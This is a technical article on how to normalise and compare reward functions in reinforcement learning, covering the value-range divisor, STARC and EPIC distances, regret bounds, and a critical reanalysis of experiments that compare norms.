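The L1, L2 and L∞ norms depend on which canonical reward we pick, but the value range doesn't. The table compares two ways of canonicalising A and C, subtracting the mean and subtracting the reward of action three:

| Divisor | A, minus mean | A, minus action three | C, minus mean | C, minus action three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| L2 | 4.47 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
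| L∞ | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Value range | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Under L1, C is 1.5 times the size of A with one canonicalisation and 3 times with the other. Under the value range, C is always 1.4 times the size of A.

The same is true in any process, because shaping shifts the best and worst values by the same amount and S′-redistribution changes neither. We can therefore compute this divisor from the raw reward, without canonicalising first.

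The final distance can still depend on the canonical reward if we measure it with, say, L2. If we use the value range there too, the choice drops out completely:

d(R₁, R₂) = max Δ(π) − min Δ(π), where Δ(π) = J₁(π)/n(R₁) − J₂(π)/n(R₂)

This formula contains only policy values, so two rewards that give every policy the same value up to a constant are interchangeable in it.

The divisor is calculated from policy values, so it also reflects how much reward an agent can collect. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 collected at every step is worth 20 in total, while a reward of 1 collected only once, after ten other steps, is worth about 0.60. The drawback is that the scale applies to only one environment, so anyone who changes the transition function or the start distribution has to recalculate the value range.

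### Finding the best and worst policies

Computing the value range means solving the process twice, once for the best policy under R and once for the best policy under −R, which is the worst policy under R. For small processes, standard planning algorithms find both exactly.

For large processes, we would have to train two agents for every reward, so comparing ten learned rewards with a true one would take 22 training runs. A distance between rewards was supposed to avoid this training. Gleave and colleagues also objected to judging rewards by training on them because a failure of training looks like a fault in the reward, and that objection applies here too.

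If we measure the policies' values accurately, the estimated gap can be too small but never too large, because any two policies that training finds have values between the true minimum and maximum. The estimate is too small when training misses the best policy, the worst policy or both, and dividing by it then inflates the normalised reward.

Suppose that training on C gets stuck on action two, which earns 4, and never reaches action one, which earns 7. The estimated range is then 4, so C becomes (1.75, 1, 0, 1, 0). Its distance from A, measured by the value range, rises from 0.571 to 1. If a second training run on an identical copy of C finds action one, the distance between C and its copy is 0.75 when it should be 0.

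An alternative that takes much less computation is the range of the raw rewards, meaning the largest single reward minus the smallest, which requires no planning. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) uses this scale. It is a natural scale for a training error, which is also a difference between raw numbers. With one state, the value range equals the raw range divided by 1 − γ. With several states, it is at most that large and can be far smaller.

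Shaping, for example, can widen the raw range without changing the value range. Suppose two states have potentials of 0 and 100, and γ is 0.9. Shaping adds 90 to every move from the first state to the second and subtracts 100 from every move back. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 5, the raw range grows from at most 5 to at least 185. An error that is small relative to the raw range may then be large relative to the most an agent could gain or lose. So the raw range is a reasonable divisor for rewards in a fixed, unshaped form, but not for comparing rewards that might be shaped differently.

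### The regret bounds

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it gives an upper bound on worst-case regret, and complete if it gives a lower bound. Their proof of soundness shows what the value range contributes.

1. The earlier argument for L∞ carries over to any distance d: a switch of policy that doesn't lower the value under R₂ loses at most 2K·d under the normalised R₁, where K is a constant (1/(1 − γ) for L∞).
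2. Multiplying by the divisor n converts this loss back into the units of R₁, giving 2K·d·n.
3. Worst-case regret is a share of the value range of R₁, so the proof needs another constant, Kₛ, such that n is never more than Kₛ times the value range.

A finite Kₛ exists for every norm, since any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within a constant factor of each other. But Kₛ can be very large. If the agent can reach a state at most once in a million attempts, a canonical reward that matters only in that state can have an L∞ norm of ordinary size but a tiny value range. If we divide by the value range, n is the value range, so Kₛ is 1 and the upper bound is 2K·d.

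In the example, dividing by the L∞ norm and measuring L∞ distance guaranteed at most 120% regret for B and 80% for C. If we instead divide the centred rewards by their value ranges, the L∞ distances from A are 0.3 for B and 0.343 for C, so the guarantees are 60% and 69%. The true figures are 50% and 57%, so the guarantees now put B and C in the right order.

The argument for the lower bound uses the set of visit-count vectors, on which J is linear. This set has an interior, so from a policy inside it we can move slightly in any direction. If R₁ and R₂ point in different directions, some move lowers the value under R₁ without changing the value under R₂, and the loss grows with the angle between R₁ and R₂. Skalse and colleagues show that this angle is at least some constant times the STARC distance, so a large distance guarantees that some harmful switch exists.

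Having both bounds also explains why any two STARC metrics agree up to constant factors. Let W be the worst-case regret. If L₁·d₁ ≤ W for one metric and W ≤ U₂·d₂ for another, then d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument works in the other direction. Nothing here uses the way the metrics are constructed, so it applies to any distance that is both sound and complete. (If R₁ is flat, we can exchange R₁ and R₂, and if both are flat, the definition of completeness requires the distance to be zero.)

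### Worst-case regret as a distance

Worst-case regret is the largest value of J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) over all pairs of policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), and a linear programme can compute it. With A as the true reward, it is 0.5 for B and 0.571 for C, the same as the figures already worked out by hand.

No switch can do more harm. An agent that ends up never taking action one averages at most 4 under either B or C, so the starting policy can't average more than 4 either. That limits the starting policy to taking action one 4/8 of the time under B and 4/7 under C. If the agent still takes action one some of the time at the end, the starting policy can take it more often too, but its probability of doing so rises by less than the final probability, so the drop between them is smaller.

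Using the value range as both divisor and distance produces the same two numbers. Subtracting the normalised B from the normalised A gives (0, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which has a range of 0.5. Subtracting the normalised C from the normalised A gives (0, −0.571, 0, −0.571, 0), which has a range of 0.571.

Part of this agreement holds in general, because worst-case regret can never exceed d with this distance. The loss under the normalised R₁ equals Δ(π₁) − Δ(π₂) plus the change in value under the normalised R₂, J₂(π₁)/n(R₂) − J₂(π₂)/n(R₂). The first part is at most d by definition, and the second is at most zero because the switch doesn't lower the value under R₂, so the constant U is 1.

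The worst-case regret does not always equal the distance. Suppose the true reward for three actions is (2, 0, 1) and the learned one is (2, 1, 0). The distance is 1, but the worst-case regret is only 0.75, from an agent that splits its time between actions one and three and then switches to action two. A loss of 1 would require a switch from action three to action two that keeps the learned value constant, but this switch raises the learned value by 0.5. In the five-action example, the agent can avoid such a rise. After normalisation, A and B both give actions one and two the values 1 and 0, so a mixture of the two can exactly match the value of action three under B. Actions one and three serve the same purpose for C.

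### EPIC measures regret against a different scale

Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound, but they measure the loss against the L2 norm of the reward. If A is the true reward and an agent follows the optimal policy for B, its loss is at most

16K · L2(A) · d / (1 − γ)

where d is the EPIC distance. K is a number such that, at any time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. With five equally likely actions, K is 5, because an optimal agent takes action one every time.

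The bound is loose in this case. Even if we take A's L2 norm to be the root mean square of its entries, 2.24, the bound is about 58 per step, but no policy can lose more than 5 per step under A. The optimal policy for B loses nothing, since it is also optimal for A.

Skalse and colleagues extend this bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but they object to using the L2 norm as its scale. If an agent loses an amount ε and the value range is only slightly larger than ε, the agent has lost almost everything it could lose, but the loss looks trivial compared with a large L2 norm. The L2 norm can be arbitrarily large relative to the value range, which is why EPIC is not sound.

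In return, the EPIC bound holds in environments that nobody has specified yet, provided the coverage distribution is broad enough. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could give a lower bound on regret under these conditions. If an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies can have the same value, so regret is zero however different the rewards are. Dividing by the value range is better when we know the environment and care about regret in it, while a scale that doesn't depend on the environment suits a reward that people will reuse elsewhere.

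### When one extreme sets the scale

The main objection to the value range is that it depends only on the best and worst policies. Consider

D = (5, 0, 0, 0, −95)

This is A with a disaster added. The gap between action one and an ordinary action is still 5, but the range is now 100, so the normalised gap shrinks from 1 to 0.05. A learned reward of (0, 0, 0, 0, −95) is only 0.05 from D, even though an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer action one to actions two, three and four.

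Whether 0.05 is the right value depends on how likely agents are to take action five. A learned reward that trains agents to avoid it has captured most of what matters if they might well take it otherwise, but has missed the only difference that matters if every competent agent would avoid it anyway.

An alternative is to divide by the gap between the best policy and a uniformly random policy. For D, the random policy averages −18 and the best earns 5, so the gap is 23. The difference between action one and an ordinary action is then 0.217 of the scale. Computing this divisor also takes only one training run, since a random policy needs no training. The divisor isn't a norm, because it gives A a size of 4 but −A a size of 1.

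The L1, L2 and L∞ norms offer no escape from the disaster in this example:

| Divisor | Gap of 5 in A | Gap of 5 in D | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.625 | 0.032 | 5% |
| L2 | 1.118 | 0.058 | 5% |
| L∞ | 1.25 | 0.065 | 5% |
| Value range | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Best minus random | 1.25 | 0.217 | 17% |

They do no better than the value range because A has only one reward that stands out, and the disaster is far larger. They behave differently when the reward is dense. Suppose half of 1,000 actions are worth 5 and half are worth 0, and one of the zeros is changed to −95. After centring, the gap of 5 keeps 96% of its normalised size under L1, 63% under L2 and 3% under L∞. It keeps 5% under the value range and 96% under best minus random. So the objection is strongest when many ordinary choices matter and the extreme is rare.

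Extreme rewards affect the value range less when they are unlikely, because the range is calculated from each policy's expected reward. If action five led to a reward of −95 only 1% of the time and to 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be −0.95 and the range of D would fall from 100 to 5.95.

### Adding rewards together

People normalise rewards to add them as well as to compare them, for instance when one decision has to serve several people whose preferences have no common unit. Philosophers face the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weight each theory's verdict by its probability.

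In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) judge scales by whether they give theories "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories have equal influence. They argue that Ted Lockhart's earlier proposal to equalise the range gives far too much influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two groups, such as the permissible and the forbidden.

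In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her utilitarianism is bounded, with ten billion happy lives as the best outcome and ten billion lives of agony as the worst. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, then lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Saving one family matters very little on that scale, so Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

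Equalising the variance reduces the imbalance. Suppose there are 1,000 options and one reward resembles D, with one option at 5, one at −95 and the rest at 0. A second reward gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the other half, which includes the option that scores 5 on the first reward. After division by the range, that option has the highest weighted sum only if the first reward has more than 95% of the weight. After division by the standard deviation, about 55% is enough.

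Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for variance. The first treats a theory's influence as its distance from total indifference, the nearest list in which every option has the same value. In Euclidean (L2) distance this is the standard deviation, up to a constant. In L1 distance it is proportional to the average distance from the median, and in L∞ distance it is half the range. So the argument favours variance only if L2 is the right distance, and they accept that it isn't obvious that it is.

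Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't know how the other theories value the options, and we raise the probability of one theory by a tiny amount. The chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the difference between their values under that theory. If the order reverses, the gain as measured by the theory is that same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging the squared difference over all pairs of options gives twice the variance. If we equalise only the chance of reversing a decision, and ignore how much the reversal matters, the quantity to equalise is the average absolute difference between options.

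When there is one state, the L2 norm of a centred reward is a multiple of its standard deviation, so the argument is a good reason to use L2 when averaging several learned rewards. It is a weaker reason when measuring how far apart two rewards are, because the rewards are not being combined to make a decision. In that case, the definition of regret gives a separate reason to use the range.

Adding rewards also makes it important to fix the scale only once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that renormalising for each new set of options can produce circular choices. Take three rewards over three actions: (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). If only two actions are available and we divide each reward by its range over those two, each reward gives one action exactly 1 more than the other, so adding them amounts to a majority vote. Action one beats action two, action two beats action three,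 and action three beats action one. Keeping the original divisor of 2 gives a three-way tie and no cycle. Since the value range changes with the environment, anyone who adds rewards across several environments should compute it over all of them together, even though that is harder.

### Min-max and mean-max

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord but preferred a different solution. His *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison* (2018) treats an agent's policies as the options and their expected utilities as the values. His "min-max" normalisation therefore divides by the value range, and his "mean-max" normalisation divides by the gap between the best policy and the average one.

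He finds that min-max has the best formal properties, one of which is that adding a duplicate action doesn't change the scale. Suppose the agent in the five-action example gets a sixth action that does the same as action two. The value ranges of A and B stay at 5 and 8. The standard deviation of A falls from 2 to 1.86, while that of B rises from 2.53 to 2.75, so their relative scale changes although the agent can do nothing new. The gap between best and random also changes, from 4 to 4.17 for A and from 4 to 4.67 for B. Someone using variance could avoid this by splitting the weight of action two between the two copies, but would first have to recognise them as copies.

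Irrelevant information causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations, and in the second it also sees the colour of some ink, which doesn't affect any reward. Its policies can now do one thing for blue ink and another for black. Most of these mixed policies have middling values in the second situation, so the variance shrinks only for rewards that depend on that situation. The minimum, mean and maximum don't change, so the ink doesn't affect min-max or mean-max. Armstrong considers the failure of variance a serious worry, because it means we can't leave out details that are irrelevant to every reward.

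Even so, mean-max appeals to him most. He thinks an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best, and he doesn't see why the worst possible policy should matter. He also suspects that a scale which depends on the worst outcome invites extortion. *Normalising Utility as Willingness to Pay* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the worst policy a clearer meaning by treating the value range as the most utility you would give up to take control back from a nemesis who wants the opposite of what you do. Later that year, in *Best Utility Normalisation Method to Date?*, he still liked mean-max but conceded that the "random policy" is not well defined. The duplicate action is a simple example, because choosing uniformly among six labels is a different policy from choosing uniformly among five.

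One reader replied to the 2018 post that min-max lets behaviour depend on extremely remote possibilities, and proposed giving one dollar the same value under every theory. Armstrong answered that the value of a dollar is a purely local property, so two almost identical utility functions could get very different weights. The reader then noticed that a theory with diminishing returns would end up with no funding, because spending less on it raises its value per dollar, which lowers its weight and reduces spending on it further. The reader still thought the idea sensible for learning one person's values, where no budget is divided among theories.

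Another reply pointed out that min-max and mean-max are often infeasible because they require searching all possible policies for the best or the worst, whereas estimating a variance requires only a sample.

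## Which divisors track regret best in experiments

Every STARC metric bounds worst-case regret, whatever its norm, so the theorems don't show which norm to divide by. To compare norms, Skalse and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of random rewards, measured the distance within each pair in 222 ways, and checked how closely each distance followed the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other. The L1 norm did slightly better than the L2 norm, and both did clearly better than the largest absolute value. They didn't test dividing by the value range.

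### How the experiment works

Each environment has 32 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and an equal chance of starting in any state. To decide where an action leads, the program draws a Gaussian number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each of the 32 possible next states, replaces every number below 1 with −20, and makes each state's probability proportional to e raised to its number. On average, about five next states keep their original numbers. Each of the others has a probability of around one in ten billion, so in practice the agent never goes there. Transitions to these states still have rewards, which causes problems for some of the distances.

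Each reward function starts as 4,096 Gaussian numbers, one for each transition. The program makes one function in five sparse by setting every entry below 3 to zero, which leaves five or six non-zero entries on average. It multiplies 70% of the functions by a random factor between 0 and 10, adds a random constant to 30%, and adds random potential shaping to half.

Two rewards drawn this way are almost always close to perpendicular, so comparing only such pairs would give only large distances. Skalse and colleagues therefore move from the first reward, R₁, to the second, R₂, in 16 equal steps, the last of which is R₂ itself, and compare R₁ with the reward at each step. With 192 environments, 16 pairs in each and 16 steps per pair, this makes 49,152 comparisons.

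For each comparison, the program finds the best and worst policies under both rewards and estimates their values from 32 simulated episodes, each with a different starting state. It then computes how much value under R₁ the agent loses by following the other reward's best policy, as a share of R₁'s value range. It repeats this with the rewards swapped and averages the two results.

The 222 distances combine a way of removing shaping, a divisor and a final distance. There are six options for the first step:

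- None leaves the reward as it is.
- EPIC and DARD use the transformations of the two older methods.
- MinimalPotential finds the smallest reward that shaping alone can produce.
- VALPotential uses a random policy's expected future reward as the potential.
- VAL, short for Value-Adjusted Levelling, does the same and then averages over next states.

Only VAL removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping, so only it yields true STARC metrics. The divisor can be L1, L2, L∞, a version of any of these weighted by the transition probabilities, or nothing. The final distance can use any of the same six norms. That gives 42 combinations of divisor and distance for each way of removing shaping except MinimalPotential, which appears with only 12.

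### Results for VAL

The table shows the correlation with regret for each plain norm after VAL:

| Divisor | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.749 |
| L2 | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| L∞ | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.756 |
| None | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.140 |

Skalse and colleagues don't specify which type of correlation they report, but the word usually means Pearson's. If so, squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in regret that a linear fit on the distance explains. With the same norm in both steps, that share is 76% for L1, 73% for L2 and 57% for L∞. Without division, it is about 2%.

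The choice of divisor affects the correlation with regret more than the choice of distance does. Averaged over the three distances, the correlation is 0.83 for the L1 divisor, 0.84 for L2 and 0.73 for L∞. The three distances differ by at most 0.03 when their correlations are averaged over the divisors. L1 has the highest single correlation, but L2 is the safer divisor for someone who hasn't decided on a distance, because its lowest correlation is 0.804 and L1's is 0.749.

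Using different norms for the divisor and the distance sometimes does no harm. An L2 divisor with an L∞ distance scores 0.858, slightly above L2 for both, and an L1 divisor with an L2 distance scores 0.870. Yet in the five-action example, both combinations put C closer to A than B is, although C has the higher worst-case regret, so three hand-picked rewards are evidently a poor guide to the average case.

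The L∞ divisor's poor performance is easier to explain. After VAL, a reward has 128 distinct values, one for each state-action pair. In a list of 128 independent Gaussian numbers, the largest absolute value is typically 2.8 standard deviations, but its ratio to the L2 norm varies by about 15% between lists. The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm varies by only about 2%. For dense Gaussian rewards, L1 and L2 are therefore almost the same divisor up to a constant, while dividing by L∞ rescales each reward by a somewhat random factor. Most of the gap between the L1 and L2 divisors probably comes from the minority of comparisons that involve sparse rewards.

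In this experiment, dividing also helps more than removing shaping. With L2 as the distance, a raw comparison has a correlation of 0.304 with regret. Removing shaping and redistribution without dividing lowers it to 0.146, dividing by L2 without removing anything raises it to 0.618, and doing both gives 0.856. This is partly because the program rescales 70% of the rewards at random and shapes only half. But learned rewards also come in arbitrary units, so the result probably holds for them too.

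### Results when redistribution remains

The other ways of removing shaping give the same order of norms, with one exception. Here the divisor and the distance are always the same norm:

| Shaping removed by | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Weighted L1 | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.618 | 0.555 | 0.598 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.814 | 0.778 | 0.554 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.552 | 0.835 | 0.831 |
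| MinimalPotential | 0.815 | 0.778 | – | – | – |
| VALPotential | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.845 |
| VAL | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.873 | 0.856 |

L1 beats L2 in every row except the first, and L∞ always comes last. The original EPIC and DARD use L2 for both steps, so their scores are 0.778 and 0.782. Switching EPIC from L2 to L1 closes almost half of its gap to VAL with L2, and switching it to weighted L2 closes more than half. Changing the norm alone therefore gives the older methods some of VAL's advantage.

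VAL still beats EPIC's transformation in 40 of the 42 combinations of divisor and distance. Eight of the ten best distances use VAL, and the other two use VALPotential. The best distance overall uses VALPotential with an L1 divisor and a weighted L1 distance, and scores 0.876.

### When the distance counts what the divisor ignores

Some mixed combinations fail completely. In the next table, each row uses one norm throughout and changes only whether the divisor and the distance have weights:

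| Shaping removed by, and norm | Both plain | Both weighted | Plain divisor, weighted distance | Weighted divisor, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, L2 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.224 |
| EPIC, L∞ | 0.554 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.052 |
| DARD, L2 | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.178 |
| VALPotential, L1 | 0.800 | 0.867 | 0.876 | −0.035 |
| VAL, L1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VALPotential falls from 0.867 to −0.035 when only the distance's weights are removed. Removing only the divisor's weights causes no drop. The problem is therefore combining a weighted divisor with an unweighted distance, rather than mixing weighted and unweighted parts in general.

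To see why, add a sixth transition to the five-action process, one that never occurs. Take two rewards that agree with A on the original five transitions and differ only on the sixth. With shaping removed but redistribution left in, they are

(4, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0) and (4, −1, −1, −1, −1, 30)

Every policy has the same value under both, so the right distance is zero. The original transitions have probability 1 and the sixth has probability 0, so the weighted L1 norm of both rewards is 8. The plain L1 norm is 8 for the first and 38 for the second. The four combinations give these distances, with the last column showing what happens if the 30 becomes 3,000:

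| Divisor | Distance | With 30 | With 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Weighted | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | Weighted | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Plain | Plain | 1.58 | 1.99 |
| Weighted | Plain | 3.75 | 375 |

A plain divisor includes the impossible entry in the reward's size, so a larger entry also makes the divisor larger, and the distance stays below 2. A weighted divisor leaves the entry out, so the entry can be arbitrarily large after division. This has no effect if the distance is also weighted, but a plain distance counts the entry in full. A few comparisons that combine a weighted divisor with a plain distance can therefore outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, whose distances all lie between 0 and 2.

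The recipe for sparse rewards probably produces the worst of them. Only about 16% of transitions are possible in practice, so a sparse reward with five or six non-zero entries has, on average, fewer than one on a possible transition. About two in five sparse rewards have none there. Suppose one of these has an entry of 3 on a transition with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Its weighted L1 norm is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by that turns the 3 into 10¹⁰.

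Skalse and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it would explain why VALPotential with a weighted L1 divisor also fails when the distance is weighted L2, with a correlation of −0.037, even though that distance gives impossible transitions almost no weight. L2 squares the entry before weighting it, so 10¹⁰ becomes 10²⁰, the weight reduces it to 10¹⁰, and the square root is still 100,000. The reverse combination, a weighted L2 divisor with a weighted L1 distance, doesn't produce such large values and has a correlation of 0.784. EPIC fails less badly than VALPotential because it averages over all next states, which spreads part of each impossible entry onto possible transitions and keeps the weighted norm from getting so small.

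Matching the norms limits the damage from redistribution but doesn't remove it, as the distance of 1.58 shows. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that S′-redistribution alone can turn any reward into two rewards that rank policies exactly as the original does but have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The paper therefore uses a STARC metric instead.

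VAL avoids this problem by averaging over next states. In the example, the sixth transition would get the same canonical reward as the possible transition with the same state and action, so the two rewards would become identical. This is also why the weights make no difference to L1 or L2 after VAL. They only divide the norm of every reward by the same constant.

As p grows in the formula for the weighted norms, the weights drop out and leave the plain L∞ norm. Yet the scores for weighted and plain L∞ differ, so the program must use a different definition for weighted L∞, most likely the largest product of a probability and an absolute reward. After VAL, that would multiply each action's value by the probability of its most likely next state, and that probability varies from action to action. A weighted L∞ divisor with a plain L∞ distance scores 0.816 under VAL, compared with 0.756 when both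 are plain.

### How much the ranking of norms is worth

Skalse and colleagues call their experiments "indicative, but not conclusive", and for the choice of norm even "indicative" may be generous.

The biggest limitation is that the experiment never compares two different learned rewards with the same true reward. It compares each R₁ only with rewards on the straight line from R₁ to a single R₂. If the divisor and the distance use the same norm, the distance from R₁ never falls as we move towards R₂, so every norm puts the rewards on that line in the same order. For example, if we go from A to B in four equal steps, the distances from A are 0.19, 0.38, 0.56 and 0.75 under both L1 and L∞. The norms give different answers about whether B or C is closer to A because B and C differ from A in different directions. So the difference between 0.873 and 0.756 can only come from how each distance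 compares across unrelated rewards, and from how closely its rise along each line matches the rise in regret. Neither directly shows which norm is better for choosing between two candidates.

The measure of regret is also narrower than the one in the theorems, because it considers only optimal policies. It would be zero for every pair among A, B and C, although worst-case regret is 0.50 for A and B and 0.57 for A and C. A distance that correctly separates A from B would therefore appear to be wrong. The introduction to the STARC paper nonetheless describes the results as a correlation with worst-case regret. Anyone could repeat the experiment with this stronger measure, because with only 128 state-action pairs a linear programme could compute it exactly for each comparison.

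The rewards used in the experiments favour L1 and L2. Gaussian numbers have no extreme outliers, and the sparse rewards are too few, and too often concentrated on impossible transitions, to represent a task with a single goal. The earlier argument that L∞ suits a sparse reward with small errors everywhere therefore hardly applies in this setting, and the results don't contradict it.

The smallest differences may be noise. The 49,152 comparisons come from 3,072 lines in 192 environments, and comparisons on the same line are far from independent. Skalse and colleagues give no error bars. A gap of 0.1 between L2 and L∞ is large enough to take seriously, but a gap of 0.003 between two combinations is not. The gap of 0.017 between L1 and L2 is in between, but it is more credible because L1 also comes out ahead with EPIC, DARD, MinimalPotential and VALPotential.

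### The divisor that nobody tested

The value range is missing from the list of divisors, which is odd, because the same paper proves that it is a norm on canonical rewards and uses it to define regret. The program had even estimated it for every reward, since it needs the best and worst policies to express regret as a share of the range. Adding it as an eighth option would have cost very little. (It would have been better to compute the values exactly than to reuse the simulated ones. Otherwise the same sampling errors would appear in both the distance and the regret, and could make them agree more than they should.)

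There is some reason to think the value range would have done well, and it may also explain why L1 did. When VAL uses a random policy, the canonical reward for a state and action is the gain from taking that action once and then acting at random, compared with acting at random throughout. The difference between any policy's value and the random policy's value is the sum of these gains, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. If every policy visited all 32 states about equally often, the value range would be proportional to the sum over states of the gap between the best and worst actions in each, and such a sum behaves more like L1 than like L∞.

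Random environments come fairly close to this condition, because an action typically leads to one of about five randomly chosen states. Most real tasks don't. In a maze, good and bad policies spend their time in different places, and some states are hard to reach. L1 counts those states in full, whereas the value range counts them only to the extent that an agent can reach them. So L1 may have performed at its best in this experiment, because it most resembles the value range in this kind of environment. Rerunning the experiment with the value range as a divisor, in both random environments and mazes, could test this conjecture.

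### Later work

The STARC paper dates from 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024. Later experiments that compare norms are hard to find. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers the distances EPIC, DARD and STARC but mentions no comparison of norms, and the newer studies each use a single norm.

That norm is usually L2. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate define one standard STARC metric and use L2 for all three steps: they choose the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm, divide by the L2 norm, and take half the L2 distance. This makes the theory neater, because the smallest equivalent reward is unique for L2 but not for L∞. It isn't a choice based on the experiment, where L1 did better. The score of 0.856 doesn't even apply to this metric, since it belongs to VAL and not to the smallest-norm canonicalisation. (The other experiment in the STARC paper,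 with a simulated robot arm, uses L2 throughout and so can't help.)

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study reward distances when the data cover only a small part of the possible transitions. EPIC averages over transitions between all pairs of states, and these averages become inaccurate when most of those transitions are missing. Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds canonicalisation terms that rely more on transitions present in the data.

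The first experiment compares a reward with a shaped copy of itself on 20-by-20 grids. The distance between the two should be zero, and SRRD gets close to zero with fewer sampled transitions than EPIC or DARD. The second experiment uses each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. It covers 28 combinations of task and reward type, in settings from grids to hospital records. SRRD is significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. For instance, with the default score in the computer game StarCraft II as the reward, SRRD identifies the right agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC.

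All of these distances use the Pearson correlation, so all of them divide by the standard deviation. The results concern canonicalisation and don't show whether another divisor would do better, and they don't measure regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC metrics out because VAL requires estimating a policy's expected future rewards, which they consider too close to the training that these distances are meant to avoid. They also call STARC's advantage in correlation (0.856 for VAL against about 0.78 for EPIC and DARD) "marginally tighter", while Skalse and colleagues call it noticeable.

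A later study that tested only EPIC found almost no overall correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines four methods that improve a reward function over several rounds, and measures the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation between distance and score is −0.08 on MT10, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and +0.08 on tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Both would be strongly negative if a small distance meant a good reward. On individual tasks the correlation is as strong as 0.4, but it is positive on some and negative on others.

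This result is compatible with EPIC's correlation of 0.778 in random environments, because the two studies measure different things. A benchmark score depends on how easy a reward is to learn from as well as on what its optimal policy does, and an agent can learn the task from a reward that differs greatly from the benchmark's. The transitions also came only from competent policies, and EPIC can be badly misleading when the data leave out what a good policy avoids, as the Mirage reward in the maze shows. Still, the result suggests that a correlation from 32-state environments with Gaussian rewards is a poor guide to realistic tasks. If EPIC, the best-known distance, can lose nearly all its predictive power on such tasks, the much smaller gap between L1 and L2 could easily vanish or change sign.

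## Constant and nearly flat rewards, which have no scale to divide by

Suppose a learned reward gives 5 to every action. In the five-action example, centring turns (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) into (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The L1, L2 and L∞ norms and the value range are then all zero, so dividing by any of them gives 0/0.

The same happens to any constant reward in a discounted task that never ends. Gleave and colleagues point out that adding c to every reward amounts to shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state, because γΦ − Φ is then equal to c. With c = 5 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −50 everywhere, and each transition receives −45 + 50 = 5. Canonicalisation removes shaping, so it removes the whole reward. (Without discounting, a constant potential cancels out completely and can't produce the constant.)

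A flat reward can also vary widely between transitions. For example, with γ = 0.9 and two states with potentials of 0 and 100, the shaping term alone is a flat reward, but it gives 90 for moving to the second state, −10 for staying there and −100 for moving back. The value range is a norm on canonical rewards, so every flat reward has a canonical form of zero.

### When episodes can end

A constant reward is not flat if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose action five ends the episode and every step up to and including the last earns 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never takes action five collects a discounted total of 10, while one that takes it immediately collects 1, so the value range is 9.

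Shaping can't cancel this reward, because the terminal state's potential must be zero. Adding 1 to each ordinary step requires a potential of −10 in the other state, which adds 10 to the final step. Subtracting this shaping from the reward leaves 0 on ordinary steps and 1 − 10 = −9 on the final step, so a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 9 for ending the episode. If every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, the constant is flat again.

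Adding a constant to a reward can reverse the ranking of policies when an action can end the episode. Suppose action one ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two rewards are (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (6, 1, 1, 1, 1). Under the first reward, the best policy takes action one immediately and earns 5. Under the second, doing so earns 6, but never taking action one earns 10. A policy worth v under the first reward is worth 10 − 0.8v under the second, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Centring turns both rewards into (4, −1, −1, −1, −1), so anyone who leaves the terminal state out of the comparison would conclude that they are equivalent.

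EPIC carries the same risk because its canonicalisation turns a constant reward c into c + γc − c − γc = 0, whatever the environment. To avoid this, we have to include the terminal state in the list of states and give it a reward of zero.

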